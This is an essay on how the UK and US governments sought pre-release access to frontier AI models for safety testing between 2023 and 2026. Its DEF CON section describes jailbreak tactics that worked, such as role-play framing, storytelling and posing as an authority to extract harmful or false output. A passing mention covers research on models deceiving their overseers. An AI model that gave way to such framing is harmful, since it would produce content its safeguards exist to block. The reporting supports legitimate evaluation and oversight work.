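By September the government was describing the pledge more ambitiously than Sunak had in June. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that the labs had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that its researchers would not be constrained in their work on evaluations. It attributed this commitment to the Prime Minister's announcement, but Sunak had promised "early or priority" access, which concerns when the UK would see a model rather than how much of it. The Taskforce was also arranging computing power for fine-tuning and for interpretability research, the study of a model's inner workings. It could do that research on openly published models, but for the labs' best systems it would have needed the kind of access that officials were still trying to negotiate at the end of September.

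In October, the claims diverged further over whether the UK already had access. On 26 October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Four days later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report that the labs had committed in June to "early and deeper access", and that it had been working with them since to secure that access.

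The second report is probably more reliable. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, led the team that needed the access, and with the summit two days away he had every reason to announce it if he had it. The labs may well have opened some models to the Taskforce by then, which would make Sunak's statement loosely true. But neither progress report names an unreleased model that the Taskforce had tested, and "deep model access" in September seems to describe what the Taskforce wanted more than what it had.

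### The Taskforce's people and money

In June the Taskforce could have done little with deep access. Its one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join the department in April. Hogarth, an investor and entrepreneur, became chair in late June, after the labs had made their promise.

Hogarth measured the team's growth by adding up its members' years of experience in frontier AI research. The total rose from three in June to 50 by 7 September and 150 by 30 October. This measure is odd because one professor can add as much to it as several younger engineers who would run most of the tests. It also doesn't distinguish full-time staff from people with other jobs, such as Yarin Gal, the research director, who kept his post at Oxford. Headcounts are more informative. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital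 Committee on 12 September that he had ten people with real frontier expertise (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

The government had given the Taskforce £100 million, which Sunak said was more than any other government was spending on AI safety. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the committee that the money was spread over five years. Another witness, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, put the cost of training and developing GPT-4 at about $100 million. On these figures, the Taskforce's entire five-year budget was roughly what one lab had spent on a single model. The comparison somewhat overstates the Taskforce's disadvantage, because testing a model costs far less than building one. The Taskforce also supported the creation of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer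 in Bristol that would let it run larger experiments.

The labs' wealth mattered most in recruitment. Hogarth said he had spent the money mainly on hiring researchers, some of whom could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. He admitted that the government could not compete on pay and appealed to people's sense of public service instead. This attracted Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms who had helped lead a large public red-teaming event that summer.

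The committee heard doubts about the team as well as praise. Baroness Harding pointed out that the advisory board included no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and asked how AI researchers alone could build effective safeguards. Hogarth replied that the Taskforce was 11 weeks old and had put national security first because delay there could have serious consequences. He also noted that the board included a practising doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Lawrence, who had worked with the government for seven years, was irritated by the suggestion that it had lacked expertise. He thought the Taskforce was getting a lot of attention for a small investment.

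Harding's criticism is fair for harms such as bias or the effects of chatbots on vulnerable people, which a security-minded team could easily neglect. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Taskforce's make-up was better suited to the job. Its advisory board, which no lab could have assembled for itself, included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; and a deputy national security adviser. Hogarth told the committee that companies had until then tried to work out the security implications of their models without a connection to the state's experts.

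The Taskforce got much of its other expertise through partnerships, and had 11 by the end of October. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks. Heidy Khlaaf, who had run the safety evaluation of an earlier OpenAI system, Codex, led the firm's work. Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive the people in charge of them. The Collective Intelligence Project helped to design tests of social effects, and OpenMined worked on software for managing access to data and models. The other partners were the Center for AI Safety, which had published the declaration on extinction, RAND, Redwood Research, Gryphon Scientific, Faculty, Advai and ARC Evals.

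### The same evaluator with a different client

TIME writes that safety testing of this kind had previously been possible only inside the AI companies. Sunak made a similar claim in his October speech, and again at the end of the Bletchley summit, according to City A.M.'s *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. But ARC Evals' earlier work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Taskforce's first progress report mentions, contradicts these claims. It would have been accurate to say that outsiders had tested unreleased models only when a lab invited them.

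ARC Evals' move to working with the Taskforce changed whom the evaluators answered to, though it added no new skill to the field. When they tested GPT-4, OpenAI set the terms, received the findings and published them first. The Taskforce was part of a government department. Its chair reported to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, the department's ministers answered to Parliament, and the Taskforce's spending appeared in the department's accounts. If evaluators working for it found something alarming, they could tell people with the authority to warn the security services or propose a law. They could also test several labs' models for one client using the same methods, which would make comparisons fairer. A lab that disliked their questions would find it more awkward to turn down a government than to stop inviting a small non-profit.

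In September, the Taskforce wrote that it would work with ARC Evals to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" in the weeks before the summit. It did not say that ARC Evals would test the labs' unreleased models, and Sunak's wording did not make clear whether the labs' promise covered the Taskforce's partners.

Public employment also brings conflicts of interest. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, and he sold holdings after reviewing them with the department's most senior official. The department could apply its conflict-of-interest rules to appointments like his, whereas a lab that recruits its own testers can set its own rules. A conflict between the government's own aims is harder to remove. Ministers wanted AI companies to expand in Britain, which TIME notes gave them a reason not to antagonise the companies whose models the government was testing. The testers had a similar reason,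 because their access depended on the labs' goodwill. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system.

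## What did the US government take on in 2023?

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on 4 May 2023, three weeks before Sunak met the heads of three labs in Downing Street. Over the next six months the Biden administration helped arrange a public hacking contest, collected voluntary promises from the companies, and ordered them to report their own test results. None of these steps gave federal officials access to unreleased models for testing, which Sunak wanted for Britain.

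### The contest at DEF CON

On the day of Harris's meeting, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) announced that seven AI developers would let the public attack their models in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. The exercise was only partly independent of the government and the developers, though the announcement described it as independent of both. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the contest, but the companies had some say in what the public would try. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who would also work with the UK Taskforce, said she had led the design of the challenges "in equal partnership" with the companies, the White House and civil society.

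Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives the organisers' figures. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Microsoft also took part. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people, including 220 community college students, held 17,469 conversations with the eight models and exchanged 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the headline figure. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to do a sum wrongly or to describe an invented mountain range as real. Participants submitted their successes through a platform built by Scale AI, and judges awarded the points.

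Many of the successful attacks needed no programming. A CyberScoop reporter watched the contest and interviewed participants for *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. One participant got a model to write a love song about the Holocaust by asking it to play an actor cast as Hitler in a musical. Another claimed to be a historian with a doctorate and kept insisting that the First Amendment included a "right to violence" until the model agreed. The judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. When a model said that doctors had more value than people in other professions, some judges thought it had ranked people by worth, while others thought it had only described a job's value to society.

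The organisers published their report in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its summary. The most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Asking for a story, asking the model to play a role and speaking with authority all worked well. This makes safeguards harder to design, because a filter that blocks such prompts would also block many harmless ones. A user with no bad intentions may also talk a model into a false answer by accident. The report was more reassuring about extremism. The models generally matched the harmfulness of what a user wrote without adding to it, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation.

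These findings describe the eight models as a group. The data did not identify which company's model had produced which answer, so readers could not tell which lab had the weakest safeguards. The models were not comparable anyway, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told CyberScoop that the organisers' agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". The report's authors included staff of Cohere and Google, and the partner companies received it for review before publication, though the authors said they had worked independently.

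The contest assessed existing systems rather than testing models before release. The White House had announced it under the heading "Public assessments of existing generative AI systems", and CyberScoop described the models as already on the market. Some of the research models may never have been on sale in the form participants saw, but the organisers did not present the contest as a pre-launch check. After observing three public red-teaming events and conducting 26 interviews, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that such events let the public judge systems only after companies have built them, although people could have helped to shape them earlier.

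The government helped to obtain access to the models. According to CyberScoop, the companies took part only because the White House got involved. Its science office also helped to design the challenges (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). Anyone could already chat with many of these models, so the White House probably helped most by getting rival companies to cooperate in a public attack on their products. The organisers would then give the companies the data to improve their models, and hoped to share it with approved researchers later.

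The organisers based the challenges on the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and most concerned false information, bias and privacy, which Baroness Harding feared the UK Taskforce would neglect. A crowd is well suited to this kind of testing because people from many backgrounds can notice a slur or a false account of local history that a virologist would miss. Crowds are much less useful for judging whether a model can help to make a pathogen, and no government would want 2,244 strangers to attempt that test.

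### The promises of July

On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The best known was to carry out "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". Independent experts would do part of this work, according to the White House summary.

The summary does not specify who would choose the experts, but the White House document with the full commitments makes it fairly clear that the companies would. Each company promised to develop its own red-teaming programme for major public releases, "drawing on independent domain experts". The document lists the dangers to consider, but it sets no minimum for the number of outsiders, the time they get or the depth of their access. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 would have satisfied this wording, even though OpenAI picked the testers and barred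 them from fine-tuning the model. The commitments were mostly a promise by seven companies to do what OpenAI had already done with GPT-4.

OpenAI's later practice fits this reading. In its update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI described red teaming its image generator DALL-E 3 under the commitments, and invited specialists to apply to a new network of testers. An open call could address one weakness of the GPT-4 tests by bringing in people whom a lab wouldn't have thought to approach, but OpenAI still ran the network. A later safety update again cited the commitments when it reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o, through what OpenAI called "our external red teaming efforts".

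The commitments also covered fewer models than the summary suggests. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a limit that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out in its annotated copy of the summary. The document gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. A company that was catching up could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without any outside test and still keep its promise. It is less clear what "current" means. The promise soon covers nearly every new frontier model if it means July 2023, but only models that surpass every earlier one if the frontier moves with each release.

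In one respect the companies promised Washington more than the three labs had promised London. They agreed to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, whereas Sunak had announced no duty to publish anything. The reports would include the results of adversarial tests relevant to whether the model was fit for release. Each company could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if it judged that publishing them would be irresponsible.

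The companies also promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it. British officials were asking for the weights around the same time. A lab could have cited its promise to the White House as a reason to refuse them, whether or not any did.

The White House attached no penalties to the commitments and described them as "only a first step" towards binding rules. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a bridge to government action and confirmed that an executive order was coming.

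### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so he based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defence. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty within 90 days, by 28 January 2024.

The duty applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. According to the text in the Federal Register, a model counted even if its safeguards stopped users from getting such help. Officials were therefore supposed to consider what the model could do without safeguards, much as a tester does with a helpful-only version.

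Because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, the order used computing power as a provisional test. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full capacity to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A computing threshold lets a company know before training whether the duty will apply, but it is crude because a more efficient company might train an equally dangerous model with less computing power. The order let the Secretary of Commerce replace the thresholds and required regular updates.

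Covered companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training of such models, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. The tests were to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had until late July 2024 to write. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

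The order's reporting duty was weaker than some accounts suggest. The interim rule covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run none had no results to send. The rule for the period after NIST's guidance seems to assume that companies would run tests, but it doesn't plainly order them to. Companies had to provide information "on an ongoing basis", and the section doesn't tie the reports to a release date. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* describes companies as required to run red-team tests and report the results before they release a model, and Singh and colleagues also describe red teaming as compulsory under the order.

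### Why a report is not a test

Suppose a lab reports that its model did not help with growing a dangerous pathogen. An official who reads this has to rely on the questions the lab chose to ask, and may not know how hard the testers tried or whether the model couldn't help or merely refused. Government testers with access to the model could rephrase the request, turn off the safeguards or follow up on a half-useful answer.

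Written reports have some advantages over tests. They can cover things a British tester could not learn by prompting a model, such as how well a lab protects its weights or what it plans to train next year. A government also needs far fewer specialists to read reports than to run tests. American companies were legally required to send their reports, while British officials had to stay on good terms with the labs to get anything. Because it required these reports, Biden's order came closer than Sunak's pledge to what Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed in June.

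The order did prepare for government testing in other ways, giving the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tools for finding out whether a model's answers could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it had classified knowledge that OpenAI's civilian testers lacked. The department was to consult private AI labs and outside evaluators, but the reporting duty did not require any lab to give it a model to examine.

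The reports also went only to the government. The section that created the reporting duty does not require anyone to publish them, so the public still depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

### The revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order had been in force for less than 15 months. If the Secretary of Commerce took the full 90 days allowed, the reporting duty lasted less than a year.

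Trump later described the step as ending his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry", in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). "Paralyze" seems too strong a word for the reporting duty. Preparing reports takes a company some staff time, but nothing in that section let an official delay a release. Trump may have had other parts of the long order in mind.

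The voluntary July commitments outlasted the legal duty imposed by the order. The companies had intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and revoking the order removed rules instead of adding them. However, the government had no means of enforcing the commitments.

### An American institute, and the two routes compared

Three days after Biden signed the order, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the end of the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also announced a partnership with a new US AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce was setting up within NIST. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the two would work "in lockstep".

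Raimondo named safety standards and the capacity to test advanced models among the aims of the British and American institutes' joint work, but the two started from different positions. The British institute took over a working team and the labs' June pledge of early access, and its first task was to prepare to test the powerful models it expected in 2024. No lab had published a promise to give the American institute early access, and the institute signed its first testing agreements only in 2024.

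| | Who obtains access | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pledge, June 2023 | The UK government, on terms still under negotiation | The Taskforce, perhaps with its partners | The Taskforce; the pledge does not mention anyone else | The lab |
| US commitments, July 2023 | Experts whom the lab brings in | The lab and those experts | The lab, and the public through the lab's own reports | The lab |
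| DEF CON, August 2023 | The organisers, with the White House's help | Members of the public | The labs and organisers first, then researchers and the public | Nobody, as the models were generally on the market already |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | No new outsiders | The lab, or testers whom it picks | The lab and the federal government | The lab |

The British government was trying to change who got access to models and who tested them, but it relied on the labs' goodwill. The US government used legal force to change who saw the results, but left the testing to the labs. A government that could both demand a lab's results and test the model itself could compare the two and notice if the lab had run only easy tests, but neither government could do both in 2023. Raimondo also spoke of expanding information-sharing on AI safety, but she did not say whether British testers would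 see the reports that American companies had to give the US government.

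## What did the Bletchley statement commit governments and companies to?

People often confuse three documents that the UK government published at its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The first is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the opening day, 28 countries, including China, India and Brazil, agreed to it along with the European Union. No companies took part. The countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI and said its developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including safety testing. They planned to work on testing tools and their own expertise, but neither China nor any other signatory agreed to a government role in testing models before release.

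The testing statement came out of a smaller meeting the next day. The UK Government lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the European Union as participants. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list. Several of these companies, including Meta and Mistral AI, had not joined the June pledge of "early or priority access". The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, called the governments signatories. That term is a little strong, because the document is a chair's statement in which the British hosts recorded what the participants had "recognised" and "acknowledged".

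The third document, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, is a press release about the second. Some reporters seem to have read only the press release. TechFinitive's *Governments vow to safety test AI. Now for the tricky bit* complained that the government's statement did not name the countries involved, but the phrase it quoted comes from the press release. The testing statement names the countries in its first sentence.

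### Who took on which responsibility

Under the testing statement, labs still design and run safety tests and find technical ways to reduce risks. Companies that deploy the models and people who use them share responsibility for safe use. Governments are responsible for the overall framework in their countries, including standards.

The new element is that governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". This commits them to less than it may seem to. A government can make sure a test happens without running it or choosing the tester. If OpenAI hired ARC Evals to examine its next model and an official confirmed that the work had taken place, the government would arguably have fulfilled its role, even though OpenAI had arranged everything much as it did for GPT-4. The governments also recognise a role without promising to perform it, and the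 word "increasing" doesn't specify how large that role should become.

The sentence covers only models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies are American, Google DeepMind is based in London, and Mistral AI is based in Paris. Read literally, the sentence would make the US government responsible for the testing of nearly all frontier models, and the British government responsible only for Google DeepMind's.

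The statement softens this limit in two ways. Governments may work with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", so American officials could ask the British to help test an American model. Governments also remain responsible for protecting their citizens from foreign models used on their territory. But this only preserves existing powers, and Britain had no AI law that entitled it to see an unreleased American model. To test most of the models it wanted to, Britain still needed the lab's goodwill, the US government's help, or both.

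The evaluations were also to follow each country's own law. In the US, President Biden's order did not require an outside test, so American officials would have to persuade a lab to accept one.

The statement is firmer on when to test and what to test for. Outside tests "should be conducted before and after" deployment, and should cover capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society more widely. Governments planned to invest in their own capacity to run such tests, but only "depending on their circumstances", which allowed a country with no frontier lab and few specialists to do very little.

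The governments also planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. This would help countries that use American models but cannot test them. Since labs sell most frontier models in many countries, it could also mean telling dozens of governments how a model's safeguards fail. The statement does not specify who would decide which results were too sensitive to share, and it does not provide for telling the public.

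Shared results are of limited use if each country tests differently, as the mismatched tests of GPT-4 and Claude had shown. Governments therefore planned to work towards common methods and exchange staff, with common standards to follow "in due course". Labs also stood to gain, because they would spend less time on one test that all the governments trusted than on ten separate ones.

### What the statement leaves out

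In the testing statement, companies are among the participants who recognised the importance of collaborating on tests and shared an "ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. The statement does not oblige any company to submit a model to a government or anyone else.

The statement sets no deadline for the first test and no minimum period between a government receiving a model and the lab releasing it. It also does not mention how much access testers would get to the models, which British officials and the labs still disagreed about in late September. If a test produced a bad result, the lab would have no obligation to delay the release or even to reply.

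People at the summit raised several of these gaps but left them for later summits in South Korea and France. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One suggestion was that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, which would create "gates" the model had to pass before deployment. Another was that governments should test models early in training.

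A week earlier, Sunak had said he did not want to legislate yet, asking how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. He proposed to build up expertise first. This is a good argument against detailed rules on how safe a model must be, but a weaker one against requiring companies to let officials examine models, since that is how officials would come to understand them. At the end of the summit, Sunak accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary at some point, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). The technology news site UKTN (2023) reported that the opposition Labour Party promised the same day to make companies submit new models for independent tests before release. UKTN could not tell whether what Sunak had just announced was voluntary or binding.

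The commitment was voluntary. TechFinitive pointed out that a company would face no punishment for releasing a model without government approval. It also doubted that governments could keep up with new models, given that OpenAI alone had released five major versions of GPT in five years.

### What the labs had written beforehand

In September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Six published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and Inflection AI followed. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine subjects the government had asked about, including evaluations and red teaming, the security of model weights, and reporting to governments.

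Officials published their own suggestions alongside the policies, including that developers employ third parties to try to hack their systems. A week before Bletchley, the government was still recommending, among other things, the kind of testing that OpenAI had arranged for GPT-4. It said the suggestions were a point of reference, not mandatory policy. The public may have wanted more. In an international survey that the government released that day, a majority in each of nine countries wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore.

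OpenAI still described outside testing as something it organised itself, and did not mention testing by a government. It did not share the weights of its most powerful models with anyone except Microsoft, its technology partner. The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability and had reviewed GPT-4 first. OpenAI had therefore already given an outsider a say over releases, but that outsider was a business partner with a stake in the product.

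Google DeepMind went further towards the British position. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) listed "structured model access for selected researchers" among the areas where it was working with the Taskforce. This probably meant something like the structured access that Bucknall and Trager had recommended, though the phrase does not indicate whether the models would be unreleased. Release decisions went through an internal council of senior staff, which recommended whether to deploy a model and on what conditions.

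In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res (2023), judged all six of the company policies he looked at inadequate. This is unsurprising, because he wanted an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI. His narrower complaint, which does not depend on that view, was that the government had asked the companies to describe their own precautions but had not arranged for anyone independent to estimate how risky each company was. He proposed a panel of independent actuaries to do this.

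Matthew Gray, who read the policies more closely for the same review, doubted that comparing them would reveal much. One company paid up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another paid up to $20,000, but a reader could not tell whether the difference mattered. Gray thought a proper judgement would need the companies' track records. This seems right for outside testing, since OpenAI's policy and the testing statement both endorse such testing in general terms, and the useful information is who tested which model, when and with what access.

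### The launch of UK AISI

Britain's contribution to the plan was UK AISI, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. The Taskforce's other job, finding uses for AI in public services, remained with the department. The government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The government hoped the evaluations would act as an early warning, though they were not to be pass-or-fail tests. It was also working on ways for companies to respond when governments identified a risk.

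The UK AI Safety Institute's first milestone in the testing statement was to have its evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. This concerned only the institute's own preparations, so it could have met the goal without receiving any unreleased models. In early 2024, the institute reported that it had begun testing before deployment.

The founding paper is cautious about access. In it, the government said that leading companies had promised the Taskforce "priority access" and that it "will seek" the same for the institute. This implies that the promise did not carry over automatically to the institute and that officials considered the matter unsettled. The sentence appears in the version that the government updated in January 2024.

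Seven company leaders welcomed the institute in remarks that the UK Government published at the launch, but none mentioned giving it access to a model before or after release. Sam Altman looked forward to progress in "the science of the measurement and evaluation" of risks. Nick Clegg of Meta hoped for "effective and workable benchmarks". Dario Amodei came closest to mentioning access when he called government capacity to "measure and monitor" models critical.

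### Did the companies promise to hand over their models?

British ministers and officials described the companies' position in much stronger terms than the companies did. In its press release, the UK government called the testing statement "a move away" from companies being solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. This was only partly right, because although governments had claimed a role in making sure that outside tests took place, the companies alone still judged whether their models were safe. UK AISI disclaimed any power to call a model safe, and no other public body took on that judgement.

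In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". He did not list the companies or explain what deeper access would involve. Quartz named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI among those that had agreed, while UKTN included xAI among those that had granted access.

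The most specific claims are in the chair's summary, where the UK government wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The testing statement instead refers to "external evaluations", which a private tester could carry out. In the summary, the government also wrote that companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and that the UK welcomed their commitments to work with the institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing". Scully (2023), a junior technology minister, repeated these last two claims almost word for word in a written statement to Parliament on 9 November.

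Outside observers often took the strong version as fact. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* describes an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing", and Pinsent Masons wrote that government officials would examine the models.

The difference began to matter in April 2024, when Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major lab to have let UK AISI test a model before release (cited in UKTN, 2024). Some AI policy observers concluded that the other labs had broken their word. Others reread the documents and replied that the companies had never agreed to such testing, and that the wording seemed deliberately chosen to avoid committing them.

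It is reasonable to think the companies promised something. The UK government described their commitments publicly on the day of the summit, while their leaders were there, and a minister then gave Parliament the same account. Officials would have taken a considerable risk by inventing it. The companies may well have given assurances at the summit, or privately beforehand, that were never published.

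Every account of a specific commitment to pre-release testing at Bletchley comes from the British side, and even those accounts are loosely worded. "To work with the Institute to allow for pre-deployment testing" could mean a promise to hand over models or only to discuss how testing might be done. "Appropriate independent evaluation" does not have to involve a government, so a lab that hired ARC Evals could claim to have provided it. The summary attributes the commitments to "companies in attendance" without naming any. Most tellingly, in its founding paper for the institute, the government treats access as something it still had to obtain.

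Judging by these texts, the companies accepted that outsiders should test frontier models before release, and probably told the UK that they would cooperate with its institute. None of them published a promise at Bletchley to give UK AISI each new model before launch. A lab that withheld its next model from the institute could fairly be criticised for falling short of what ministers had announced, but not for breaching the testing statement. The looser June pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to withhold a model. By May 2024 the AI Safety Institute was describing the Bletchley agreement more modestly, writing that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

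## Did the labs hand over models before release?

Several companies did give governments unreleased models, whatever they had promised at Bletchley. By January 2025, UK AISI had tested at least one model each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI before its launch. The record since then is patchy, because much of it consists of remarks in the labs' launch documents, brief official statements and press reports based on unnamed sources. Where no test is recorded, the lab may have refused access, or the test may simply not have been announced. By 2026, access no longer depended only on the labs' willingness. That September, the White House reportedly asked two American labs to keep new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them.

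### The first British tests

Three months after the summit, Hogarth (2024) announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that UK AISI had started testing models "from leading AI companies" before release. He did not name the models or the labs. He also wrote that companies at Bletchley had agreed that governments should test their models before release, which went further than the testing statement.

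Hogarth's use of the plural is hard to reconcile with Politico's report in April that only Google DeepMind had given the institute such access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. He may have been writing loosely about several models from one lab, or Politico's sources may not have known about every test. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February and was still building its tests, so testing could well have started slowly even if every lab had been eager to take part. Meta's absence mattered more than the others' because Meta then released its main models for anyone to download and could not have recalled one if a later test had found a problem.

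Google's Gemini Ultra is a likely candidate for the first test. In January 2025, TIME cited three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter who said that the institute had examined the model before its public launch. Two of them said it had found no significant new risks. The article does not date the test, but the account fits Politico's description of Google DeepMind as the first lab to cooperate. If this was the testing Hogarth had in mind, the public waited 11 months to learn the model's name.

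Anthropic had a model tested before release within about two months of Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a post by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, saying that the company had worked with UK AISI on "a pre-deployment test" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released in June 2024. The criticism in April may have hurried Anthropic, though the company and the institute may equally have been preparing the test for months. OpenAI gave the institute its o1 model before launching it later that year. TIME reports that both labs mentioned the British tests in the documents they published with the models, so the evidence for these two tests is firmer than for Gemini Ultra.

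By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. TIME does not say when the institute tested the other 13. Some may have been unreleased models that nobody had announced, but fewer than one in five of the 16 are publicly known to have been tested before release, which was the promise ministers had described at Bletchley.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models "prior to and following their public release". These were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, but their wording improved on the June 2023 pledge to Britain by explicitly including access before release.

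The agreements also brought the two governments closer. The American institute and UK AISI had agreed in April 2024 to develop tests jointly, and the American institute now planned to work with UK AISI when giving the labs feedback on safety. The British institute had about ten times as much money, by TIME's estimate, while the American one had the advantage that most of the labs were American. Together they tested a version of Claude, apparently the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released that autumn. A joint test let the labs satisfy both governments with one set of preparations.

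In an October 2024 national security memorandum, the Biden administration told the American institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, on classified evaluations. UK AISI could not easily do such evaluations because it had to test Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 without entering any classified information.

TIME suggested in January 2025 that the Americans might be better placed to lead if they ever chose to secure access for themselves alone. But it noted that Donald Trump's election victory had made the American institute's future uncertain, and thought the British institute's selling point might be its stability.

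The American institute survived, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its work that year on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for a user, shows how loosely companies and officials can use the term "early access". According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI received the product before release, which helped its team understand how the system was built. In July, the team attacked the released version and found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's early access thus served as preparation for an attack made after release, but a record that notes only when access began would count this as a test before release.

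On 5 May 2026, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to five. xAI had attended the Bletchley meeting but had not joined the British pledge of June 2023.

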